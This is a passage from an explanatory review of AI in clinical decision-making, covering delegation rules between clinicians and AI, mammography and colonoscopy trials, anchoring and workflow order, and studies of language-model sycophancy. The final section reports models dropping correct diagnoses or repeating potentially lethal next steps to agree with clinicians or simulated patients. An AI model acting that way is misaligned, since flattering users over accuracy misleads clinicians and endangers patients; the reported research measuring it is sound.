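Experience may help clinicians interpret abstention correctly. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a clinical decision support tool, the false negative rate was 13 percentage points higher with abstention than without AI. Among the 78 who had used one, it was only 2 points higher, and accuracy was the same as without AI. However, the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups reliably. Nobody yet knows whether a short training course would have the same effect.

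### Choosing who decides

Selective prediction leaves every decision to the clinician. Delegation is a broader approach, in which a rule assigns each case to the clinician alone, the AI alone, or the clinician with AI advice. For each AI output, the rule chooses the option with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost = cost of a missed diagnosis × expected errors + cost of the clinician's time

The expected errors are weighted by how harmful they are. In the invented example below, a missed diagnosis costs $1,000, unnecessary follow-up costs $500, and a clinician's time costs $10 per case.

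| AI's output | AI alone | Clinician alone | Clinician with AI | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $30 | $60 | $50 | AI alone |
| 45% | $275 | $190 | $210 | Clinician alone |

If the AI gave a 3% probability of disease, it would classify the disease as absent and miss it in 3% of such patients, at an average cost of $30. At 45%, it would recommend follow-up, because the threshold is 33% when a missed diagnosis is twice as bad as a false alarm. Follow-up would be unnecessary for 55% of these patients, at an average cost of $275. The clinician's costs are calculated from assumed error rates, plus the $10 for time.

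When errors cost less, it can be better for the AI to decide alone. If a missed diagnosis cost only $50, for example, the AI's errors at an output of 45% would cost about $14 per patient. The clinician's errors would cost $9, but the clinician's time would add $10, for a total of $19.

CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023, was an early medical system of this kind. It learned from past cases when to accept the AI's answer and when to leave the decision to clinicians. On old mammograms from the UK, it produced 25% fewer false positives than two radiologists with a third to settle disagreements, without missing more cancers, and it reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. But the researchers calculated these results from decisions that clinicians had already made, so the results cannot show how clinicians would behave if they knew that the AI had passed a case to them. CoDoC also had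 no option to show clinicians the AI's prediction.

### Why few X-rays went to radiologists with AI

Agarwal and colleagues compared all three options using the results of their radiology experiment, focusing on white patches in the lungs. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient, roughly what they had paid. They estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that a false positive was half as bad as a false negative. They did not know the dollar cost of a missed finding, so they calculated the best rule for a wide range of costs.

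If a missed finding costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. As the cost rises, radiologists take on more cases, but never more than 51% of the total. Most of these cases go to a radiologist who does not see the AI's prediction.

Showing radiologists the AI's prediction was rarely the best option. It helped when the AI was confident that a patch was absent, but the AI alone was even more accurate, and the assistance did not save time. When the AI was unsure, radiologists did better than the AI, and usually did better still without seeing its prediction.

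A radiologist working alone took 2.8 minutes per patient and made errors equivalent to about 12 missed findings per 100 patients. The most accurate delegation rule reduced those errors and saved $4.90 of a radiologist's time per patient.

If radiologists used the AI's predictions perfectly, many more cases would go to radiologists with AI once a missed finding cost more than $100. Even at $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because on those X-rays a perfect user would always reach the same decision as the AI. The small role for assisted radiologists therefore comes from how they used the predictions. Better training could make assistance worthwhile, but the experiment did not test this.

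For the faint patch with an output of 55%, the rule would probably have the radiologist decide without seeing the AI's prediction. But the rule uses only the AI's output, so it treats sure and unsure radiologists alike. A sure radiologist would be better off without the 55%, but an unsure one might still benefit from seeing it. A rule that also used the clinician's confidence could treat them differently, if that confidence were reliable.

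Agarwal and colleagues calculated this rule from existing readings and did not try it on new patients. Radiologists might behave differently if they knew they were getting only the cases that were difficult for the AI. The analysis also covers one finding at a time, whereas a radiologist has to report everything on the X-ray. If the AI decides whether there is a lung patch but a radiologist still has to look for rib fractures, delegation saves much less time.

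### A direct test outside medicine

One experiment tested delegation on new cases, but in fact-checking rather than medicine. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked American adults, who could search the internet, to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated these estimates.

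In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability for every statement. They were less accurate than the AI when that probability was below 33% or above 69%, and more accurate when it was between those values. At 50%, for example, where the AI was no better than chance, they were right 62% of the time.

The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide the cases where its confidence was high and to give people the uncertain ones along with the AI's probability. The researchers then tested this policy and several alternatives with 2,000 new participants.

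| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People with the AI's probability for every statement | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI for confident cases, people without its probability for the rest | 74.7% |
| AI for confident cases, people with its probability for the rest | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between the AI and people worked better than using the AI alone or showing people the AI's probability every time. Showing the probability on the uncertain cases added only 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Middling predictions did harm in the radiology experiment but made almost no difference here. One likely reason is that people's judgements here were only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.2 or lower), so they had less shared evidence to count twice than radiologists, who look at the same X-ray as the AI.

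The experiment also tested a simpler display for people who judged every statement. Instead of an exact probability, they saw one of three averages: 24%, 57% or 81%. Their accuracy was 72.5%, no worse than with exact probabilities. This suggests that an AI could give a plain "uncertain" signal instead of abstaining, without losing much useful information. Clinicians might be less likely to misinterpret that signal than silence, but the experiment didn't test this.

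People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. In a hospital, the same behaviour could free time for difficult patients, but it would also make the AI's confident errors harder to catch. Other parts of the experiment transfer less well to medicine. The participants were not experts, the statements had definite answers, and every error counted equally, so there was no equivalent of a treatment threshold.

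Dividing cases between people and an AI helps less when the AI is better. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026. The best policy would still send a substantial share of statements to people, though a much smaller one than with GPT-4o, and would be barely more accurate than the AI alone.

### What the MASAI trial tested

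The Swedish MASAI trial, reported by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, tested using AI to decide which screening mammograms needed two radiologists. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. The AI gave each woman's mammograms a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

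The radiologists saw the score every time. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also see marks on suspicious areas, but only after looking without them. If a woman's risk was in the highest 1%, the researchers told the radiologists to recall her for more tests unless the AI was obviously wrong. The AI never made the final decision, and two radiologists could discuss a difficult case at a consensus meeting.

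Lång and colleagues reported early results for the first 80,033 women, about half of whom had AI-supported screening. In that half, radiologists found most of the cancers among the few women with a score of 10.

| AI risk score | Radiologists per mammogram | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

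The AI-supported group needed 44% fewer readings than the standard group, and the share of women recalled unnecessarily was the same (1.5%).

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial aimed to check that fewer readings would not lead to more interval cancers, the ones diagnosed between screening rounds, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of at most 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The interval therefore allows for some increase but excludes one of 20%.

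Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detection did not come from recalling more healthy women.

MASAI's rule gives difficult cases a second radiologist but, unlike selective prediction, does not withhold the AI's opinion on them. The score measures risk, not the AI's uncertainty, but a high score can still leave a lot of doubt because so few of the women screened have cancer. Radiologists found cancer in only 28% of the 490 women in the highest risk group. A score of 10 therefore probably covers many of the borderline cases, where the decision to recall is difficult.

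The trial cannot show whether AI advice improved decisions on ambiguous mammograms in particular. It compared two complete ways of working, so the higher sensitivity could have come from the risk scores, the marks, the second radiologist for high scores, or the instruction about the highest 1%. Radiologists did not record how sure they were before seeing the score. Consensus meetings, the closest measure of doubt, were about equally common in both groups, but their frequency does not show whether decisions became more accurate.

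A trial could test how the AI's predictions affect radiologists in ambiguous cases by asking for their answer and confidence first, then showing the prediction for a random half of the cases they were unsure about. The MASAI trial took place in one Swedish screening centre with mostly experienced radiologists, and it covered only one screening round (AJMC, 2026). Radiologists who use the system for years may come to rely on its low scores more than those in MASAI did.

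### The argument for AI alone

Neither group in MASAI left decisions to the AI alone. In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and three co-authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that letting AI decide alone may soon be the best option for some kinds of care. Co-author Vinod Khosla is a prominent investor in AI companies. According to Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, the four conclude that generative AI already matches or outperforms doctors at five tasks, including diagnosis and choosing treatments. They also predict that autonomous AI will be ready for at least some real medical work by 2030.

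The essay also argues that human supervision could make care worse. It claims that keeping humans in the loop is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance" (quoted in Medical Economics). Emanuel says this is because doctors are likely to make more mistakes by overruling the AI (Chief Healthcare Executive, 2026).

A simple example shows why this could get worse as AI improves. Suppose each case has two possible answers, and a clinician is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the AI's. When the clinician and the AI disagree, the clinician can't tell which is right and overrules the AI half the time.

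| Accuracy of AI alone | Share of disagreements in which the AI is right | Accuracy with the clinician supervising | Loss from supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69% | 85% | 5 points |
| 98% | 92% | 89% | 9 points |

As the AI improves, supervised care improves too, but by less than the AI alone, so the gap between them widens. Some of the evidence fits this pattern. The endoscopists who overruled an accurate AI did worse with its help than the AI did alone. The people in the fact-checking experiment who saw the AI's probability for every statement also did slightly worse than the AI alone.

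However, these results compare AI alone with people who can overrule it on every case. In the fact-checking experiment, dividing the cases between AI and people did better than either of these approaches. In the radiology experiment, the AI outperformed most of the radiologists, but the most accurate rule for assigning cases gave radiologists about half of them. An AI can be more accurate than clinicians on average but less accurate on the cases where it is unsure, so its average accuracy does not justify removing clinicians from those cases. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that this argument gets weaker as AI improves.

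The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a breast screening trial in which AI alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). The AI replaced only the two initial readers. Radiologists still discussed the mammograms it flagged before recalling anyone, and they made the final decision on doubtful cases.

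### The American Medical Association's reply

The American Medical Association (AMA) says physicians must stay involved. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. The AMA's new framework, quoted by Chief Healthcare Executive, makes physicians responsible for "navigating uncertainty" and for decisions that reflect each patient's preferences and goals.

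That is a good objection to automating decisions that depend on the patient's values, such as whether to take warfarin. But it does not answer the narrower claim that doctors can make a diagnosis worse by overruling a more accurate AI. It also does not show that only a doctor can find out what a patient wants, since a language model can ask too. Whyte's other argument, that people with chest pain would not want a language model to treat them in an emergency department, is about what patients prefer, not which option saves more lives.

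In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji gives a different reason for caution, based on medicine's long experience with quality improvement. Hospitals have tried to improve care by identifying processes associated with good outcomes and measuring how well staff carry them out. Accuracy on a diagnostic task also measures how well a process is carried out, and an AI that scores higher on it may not make patients healthier.

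These policies are hardest to compare in ambiguous cases, where a different expert panel might reverse the result. Later outcomes would be a fairer test. For a patch on a lung scan, researchers could compare how many cancers each policy found early and how many healthy people had unnecessary biopsies.

Even where AI alone proved better, a hospital would have to settle who is responsible for the AI's errors. Owens reports that liability and payment for AI care remain largely unresolved in the United States. In August 2026, the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices there, published a discussion paper that considered assessing generative AI devices in a similar way to physicians. Doctors are assessed partly on knowing when to ask for help, so an AI assessed this way might also have to show that it can recognise cases it should pass to someone else.

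## Whether the clinician or the AI goes first

A hospital that gives clinicians AI advice has to choose when the advice appears. It can show the AI's answer from the start, hide it until the clinician has recorded an answer, or show it only when the clinician asks. The timing matters because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees or gives.

### Three ways to order the work

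The table compares the three workflows when a radiologist cannot tell whether a faint patch is a nodule and the AI gives a 55% probability that it is.

| | AI first | Clinician first | Advice on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Steps** | The radiologist sees the 55% with the X-ray, then decides | The radiologist records an answer, sees the 55%, then keeps or changes the answer | The radiologist reads the X-ray and chooses whether to look at the AI's output |
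| **Anchoring** | Towards the AI's answer | Towards the radiologist's own first answer | Towards whatever the radiologist thought before asking |
| **Effort** | One decision per case | Two decisions per case | Extra work only when the radiologist asks |
| **Noticing a disagreement** | Hard, because the radiologist has no separate answer to compare | Easy, and software can point it out | Impossible unless the radiologist asks |
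| **If the radiologist starts unsure** | The AI's answer may end the search for evidence early | The radiologist notices a disagreement but has little reason to prefer their own answer | The radiologist will probably ask, if they realise they are unsure |

Hospitals can also mix these workflows. In the MASAI trial, radiologists saw the AI's risk score from the start but saw its marks on the mammogram only after an initial look at the image.

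Many specialists favour having the clinician go first. Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, calls this "the cheapest available protection against anchoring on someone else's answer" in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*. Pesapane cites the eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, in which readers searched mammograms slightly less when the AI had missed a cancer. If readers search the image before seeing the AI's output, the AI cannot shorten that first search. But Pesapane's own experiment suggests that the protection is limited.

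### Mammograms with altered advice

Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, tested both orders with six breast radiologists. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, each radiologist read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: first alone, then with an AI's suggested category on a scale like BI-RADS, and finally with that category and a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI's suggestion.

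The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's suggestions up or down by one category. Each of the two sessions with AI included 180 readings in which the radiologists saw an altered suggestion before answering and another 180 in which they saw one after answering.

| | AI suggestion only | AI suggestion with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| AI first: the radiologist followed the altered suggestion | 36.1% | 17.8% |
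| Clinician first: the radiologist changed a right answer to match it | 33.9% | 17.2% |

Without heat maps, the two orders differed by only four readings out of 180, which could easily be due to chance. The two rates also counted slightly different things. A radiologist who saw the AI first and chose the altered category counted as having followed the AI, even if they would have chosen that category anyway, whereas in the clinician-first readings only a radiologist who started with the right answer could count as misled. Both counting rules make the clinician-first order look safer, so the experiment gives little support for it.

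Heat maps roughly halved both rates, but the radiologists always saw them in the third session, after reading every mammogram twice. The adjusted odds ratios of 0.56 and 0.61 imply a smaller effect, with both rates falling to about 24%. The heat maps may also have given the radiologists a clue that they would not get in a clinic. If the maps still showed the model's original analysis, they could have conflicted with the altered suggestion and hinted that it was wrong. When a real AI makes a mistake, its heat map comes from the same mistaken analysis.

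The two least experienced radiologists followed altered suggestions in 41.7% of AI-first readings and the two most experienced in 30.0%, but groups of two are too small to show much about the effect of experience. The AI was also wrong far more often than a hospital's system would be. The experiment still shows that radiologists can abandon a correct answer they have already recorded, and they may do so often.

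### A trial with 70 physicians

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared having the physician go first with having the AI go first in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They gave 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, up to six written cases based on real patients. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with instructions for working with a physician.

In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted each case into the system and could read its diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. In the clinician-first group, 43 physicians answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted in the case and their answers. The system gave its own analysis, followed by a table comparing the two sets of diagnoses, with criticism of each one. The physicians then kept or revised their answers. The AI-first group could also ask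 for this table.

Graders scored each answer without knowing where it came from. The 19-point scale covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians scored clearly higher with AI than with conventional resources, whether they or the AI went first. Scores were 3 points higher when the AI went first, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of clinician first to 7.6 in favour of AI first). Everett and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a gap of 10 points. The abstract reports a score of 90% for the AI alone, apparently the median.

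The AI-first group scored a statistically significant 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most directly affect a patient. One likely reason is that the AI was usually better than the physicians, so being drawn towards its answer raised their scores. The trial did not report results separately for ambiguous cases, where the AI may have no such advantage.

The 75% comes from the clinician-first group's first answers, so part of the group's rise to 82% could come from looking at the case a second time. After these physicians consulted the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The clinician-first order may also take longer. Physicians in that group spent an average of 688 seconds on a case, compared with 631 in the AI-first group, but this difference could be due to chance. The difference grew to 92 seconds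 and became statistically significant when Everett and colleagues excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

### When the clinician's answer changes the AI's

Putting the clinician first created a different problem in this trial, because the physicians' answers influenced the model. Its instructions, quoted in the 2025 preprint *From Tool to Teammate*, were to analyse the case before considering the physician's input. To check whether it had done so, Everett and colleagues compared its output in 29 cases from each group with the first answers of physicians in the clinician-first group.

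| | Model had not seen the physician's answers | Model had seen them |
|---|---|---|
| All three of the physician's diagnoses were in the model's list | 3% | 48% |
| All of the physician's next steps were in the model's list | 24% | 52% |

A model that repeats a physician's guesses could badly mislead a physician who is unsure. Suppose the physician types in three guesses and the model includes all three in its own list. The physician may take this as independent confirmation, even though the model has partly repeated what the physician told it. This is another example of signal dependence neglect, but the overlap here comes from the conversation rather than a shared X-ray.

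A hospital can prevent the physician's answer from influencing the model by having the software save the model's analysis before the model receives that answer. The physician and the model then each reach an answer without seeing the other's. An image classifier doesn't need this safeguard, because its input doesn't include the radiologist's opinion.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* found that clinicians rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing suggestions from GPT-5, a newer model. Clinicians who saw the suggestions included the right diagnosis in their top three in 57.5% of difficult kidney cases, compared with 37.2% for clinicians without AI. However, GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1% of cases, and clinicians who are right in about a third of cases have few right answers to lose. The result is encouraging for an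 accurate model, but it does not show how clinicians would respond to a wrong suggestion on a case they had solved.

### Advice only on request

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of optional AI access that included the written cases later used by Everett and colleagues. Fifty physicians worked with conventional resources, and half could also consult a language model as they wished. The median score was 76% with access to the model and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

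Physicians in the later trial scored 7 to 10 points higher with AI than with conventional resources, although the model alone had performed about equally well in both trials. This suggests that physicians get less from a model when they have to decide what to ask it. But the trials also differed in other ways. About 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one. The later system also compared and criticised diagnoses. Neither trial tested a system that physicians consulted only when they felt unsure.

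Some further evidence suggests that clinicians do better when they use the AI throughout a case. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies of human-AI teams in healthcare. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one side handed the case to the other. Comparisons across studies are weak evidence, because the studies that used one workflow may also have had easier tasks or better AI.

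### Why committing first does not protect an unsure clinician

Recording an answer first can help clinicians stick to it, but this does less for a clinician who is unsure. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues used for radiologists, a clinician's new log-odds are b × the AI's evidence plus d × their own log-odds. When the clinician is unsure, their own log-odds are close to zero and add little to the total.

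Suppose a clinician who sees the AI's output first gives their own opinion half weight (d = 0.5), while one who commits to an opinion first gives it full weight (d = 1). Both give the AI's evidence half weight (b = 0.5). The patient is healthy, but the AI's output is strong evidence of disease (+2 in log-odds). The table shows each clinician's final estimate.

| Clinician's own probability of disease | Final estimate, AI first | Final estimate, clinician first |
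|---|---|---|
| 20% | 58% | 40% |
| 45% | 71% | 69% |
| 50% | 73% | 73% |

If the treatment threshold is 50%, committing first keeps the clinician who started at 20% from treating a healthy patient, but it makes no difference to the one who started at 50%. That clinician's own log-odds are zero and multiplying them by any weight still gives zero, so the AI's evidence alone determines which side of the threshold they end up on.

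Noticing a disagreement does not solve this problem either, because it shows only that one side is wrong. It can even be a distraction when the two sides barely differ. If the radiologist puts the chance of a nodule at 48% and the AI puts it at 55%, software that compares yes-or-no answers would report a conflict. Recording the probabilities instead would show that both are unsure and that the case needs more information, such as an earlier X-ray.

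*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how people's confidence in their own first answer affects whether they switch to an AI's answer. In the study, 27 lay people solved visual puzzles and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before seeing the AI's answer. Each extra point of confidence cut the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%, so someone with a confidence of 2 had about five times the odds of switching as someone with a confidence of 5. The radiology residents studied by Cîrlig and colleagues also answered first and showed the same pattern.

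Switching answers more often when unsure can be sensible. The puzzle solvers were right 37.0% of the time alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. But it becomes a problem when the AI is wrong on the cases people find hard, because those who first answered with low confidence are the most likely to change their answer.

Committing to an answer first can still help an unsure clinician if it improves the first reading. A radiologist who has to write an answer may look harder at the patch, or request the old X-ray, before they can rely on the AI's 55%. But on a busy day, they might enter a quick guess just to see the AI's output.

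### Making clinicians reason before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing means adding steps that make people reason before they can accept advice. The simplest example is having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. A system can also make them list the evidence against their diagnosis, wait before the AI's answer appears, or explain why they changed their mind.

The trial by Everett and colleagues included several such steps. All the physicians had to list findings for and against each diagnosis, and the system produced a table showing where it and the physician disagreed. But no group used the same AI without these steps, so the trial cannot show how much they helped. The steps also did not always work as planned. The table failed to appear in 10% of clinician-first cases, and 14 of the 43 physicians in that group entered only the required text and did not discuss the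 case further with the system, although all 14 still changed something in their answers.

Sakamoto and colleagues tested one forcing step in a small clinical experiment in Japan. Making physicians judge the AI's list did not detectably improve their own diagnoses. It might be more useful for an unsure clinician to ask which finding would settle the question and whether anyone has looked for it.

When Cohen and colleagues added an explanation after the AI's answer, participants became more confident, but their accuracy stayed about the same (48.8%).

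A system could also ask for a reason whenever a clinician changes an answer. When Cîrlig and colleagues asked residents why they had changed a mammogram's classification, the reasons were fairly evenly divided among a finding they had overlooked, greater trust in the AI, and other or unclear reasons. A hospital could ask a colleague to review changes based only on trust in the AI, but residents might stop choosing that reason if they learned it led to extra review.

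Another approach takes the final choice away from the unsure clinician. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, an AI and a person each graded photographs of the back of the eye, and an arbitrator resolved their disagreements. This required much less human reading than having two people grade every photograph, and accuracy was comparable in some settings. If each reader worked without seeing the other's grade, neither could anchor on it. The arbitrator could still anchor on either grade, though, and the method would miss ambiguous cases where the person and the AI made the same mistake.

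### How jurors judge the order

A hospital may prefer one order for legal reasons. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* (*Nature Health*, March 2026). They asked 282 people to imagine themselves as jurors in an invented malpractice case. In the case, an AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which can worsen bleeding, and suffered permanent brain damage.

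Half of the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. The others read that the radiologist had looked twice, first without the AI and then with it. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, but 74.7% of the first group found a breach of the duty of care, compared with 52.9% of the second.

Bernstein and colleagues did not ask participants for their reasons. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, jurors may have seen the second reading as a sign of careful judgement. The result gives radiologists a legal reason to read first, but does not show that doing so makes patients safer. Even with two readings, more than half of participants sided against the radiologist.

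The order of reading accounts for only part of the legal pressure. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an earlier experiment with the same invented case, in which participants were less likely to blame a radiologist who had agreed with the AI. Co-author Grayson Baird says radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a mistaken disagreement "will be used against you". An unsure radiologist could therefore read first, as the jurors preferred, and then switch to the AI's answer for legal safety. Baird adds that this may lead to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients.

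A written first answer could also count against a radiologist. If the radiologist recorded the bleed and then dropped it because the AI marked the scan as normal, the record would show that they gave up the right answer. Bernstein and colleagues did not test this situation, or a first reading of "unsure". It is unknown whether reading twice reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

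### Whether clinicians lose practice

Reading first also gives clinicians regular practice at deciding without help. Lenharo's *Is AI ruining our skills?* cites a 2026 survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The evidence on whether this happens is mixed, as two studies of colonoscopy show. During a colonoscopy, AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen while a doctor searches the bowel for growths with a camera.

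The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The study compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI before the centres introduced it with 648 done without AI in the following months, when the centres regularly used AI for other patients. Endoscopists found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones, Sánchez reports. That is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way.

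The AI may not have caused the fall. Rosenbluth points out in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that the endoscopists did about twice as many colonoscopies after the AI was introduced, so they may have paid less attention to each one.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp (a growth in the bowel lining) at least 5 mm across.

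| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced endoscopists while they were using it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate changed significantly from the first phase to the last. But the study does not rule out a loss of skill, because the 95% confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. AI had not raised the experienced group's detection rate, so they may never have relied on it much.

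The less experienced endoscopists were still learning and had about 17 more months of practice by the final phase, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss caused by AI. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies each in that phase.

The timing of the unaided work may explain part of the difference between the two studies. The Polish endoscopists switched between procedures with and without AI and may have searched less carefully out of habit when it was off, whereas the Norwegian endoscopists knew that the AI was no longer available.

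In both studies the AI marked growths while the doctor was still searching, so neither can show whether searching before the AI does would preserve skill. A trial could test this by having some endoscopists examine each section of bowel before the marks appeared, then comparing their unaided detection rates with the other endoscopists' a year later. The trial would also need to measure decisions about doubtful growths, because finding a growth and judging whether it is dangerous are different skills.

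## How a language model should answer a clinician who is unsure

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the language model's answers were closer to the physicians' when it had been given theirs first. Even a short question can reveal what a clinician suspects. If a doctor types "could this be pneumonia?", the reply may favour pneumonia partly because the question mentioned it.

### What the question gives away

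In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions of eight models, using various reasoning settings, on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They gave each version each case alone, then again with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis.

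When the clinician's list left out the right diagnosis, the models' own lists included it less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from zero for one version of Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points for the older GPT-4o. When the clinician's list contained the right diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 points more often, although they may just have copied it. Expert raters judged that some of the misguided clinician's next steps could have killed the patient. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of these steps at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting repeated 11%.

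A clinician can reveal a leaning without naming a diagnosis. *CLIMB* (2026) tested models on consultations with patients who had two equally severe conditions. GPT-5.6 found the condition whose symptoms came up first about twice as often as the other. A doctor who suspects heart failure will probably mention the swollen ankles first. In *Using secure artificial intelligence agents integrated within the electronic medical record*, AI agents judged whether blood cultures had been appropriate. They tended to side with the care team even when their instructions were neutral, and the word "sepsis" in the notes influenced them.

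A reply can also express a doubt so briefly that a busy clinician could easily miss it. *MedRedFlag* (2026) examined patients' questions that rested on false assumptions. Physicians reviewed ten replies in which GPT-5 corrected the assumption, and in three of them the correction took up 5% of the text or less.

### How often models abandon a right diagnosis

A model is sycophantic when it agrees with a user at the expense of accuracy. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models for this on 1,035 written cases. Each model received all the findings, gave a diagnosis, and was then told that either experienced clinicians or neighbours with no medical training favoured a particular wrong one. The models could decline to give a diagnosis at any point. For each of four models, the table shows the share of all cases in which the model first gave the right diagnosis but did not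 keep it.

| Model | Switched to a wrong diagnosis after hearing from clinicians | Declined to answer after hearing from clinicians | Either, after hearing from neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.2% | 4.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.7% | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 30.9% | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| Med42-70B (medical) | 33.1% | 6.3% | 2.3% |

It is reasonable for a model to give an experienced clinician's opinion more weight than a neighbour's, and the experiment was designed so that the clinicians were always wrong. But the clinicians offered no new findings, and the models rarely declined to answer, though they could have. When GPT-5-mini switched to a wrong diagnosis, that diagnosis was the suggested one 88% of the time.

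These are mostly small or older models. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including two newer ones, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. A simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms. When the patient's suggestion was a close alternative to the right diagnosis, the nine models adopted it in 32.1% of conversations on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 10.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. When the patient named an invented disease, the rates for these two models were 0% and 2.8%.

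Models are therefore worst at resisting plausible mistakes, the kind an unsure clinician is likely to make. GPT-5.6 Luna also changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a close alternative, mostly to a diagnosis the patient had not suggested. A model may change its answer only because it was challenged. However, many of the cases were very hard, so some of the diagnoses that models abandoned were probably wrong.

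Sycophancy is rarer on questions with a documented answer. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials with five open models and 500 general medical questions. After answering correctly, the models gave in to a false claim 7.0% of the time. The rate was 9.0% when the user claimed to be a physician and 5.1% when the user was a layperson. The rate varied more between questions than between models, so a model's overall rate is a poor guide to how it will behave on a particular case.

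### What a model's agreement is worth

A model that never changed its answer would be no better, because the clinician is sometimes right. Lopez and colleagues also had a simulated clinician argue with the models, for the right diagnosis when the model was wrong and for a plausible wrong one when it was right. The last column of the table shows how much a clinician should learn when the model changes its answer to agree with them, calculated from those results.

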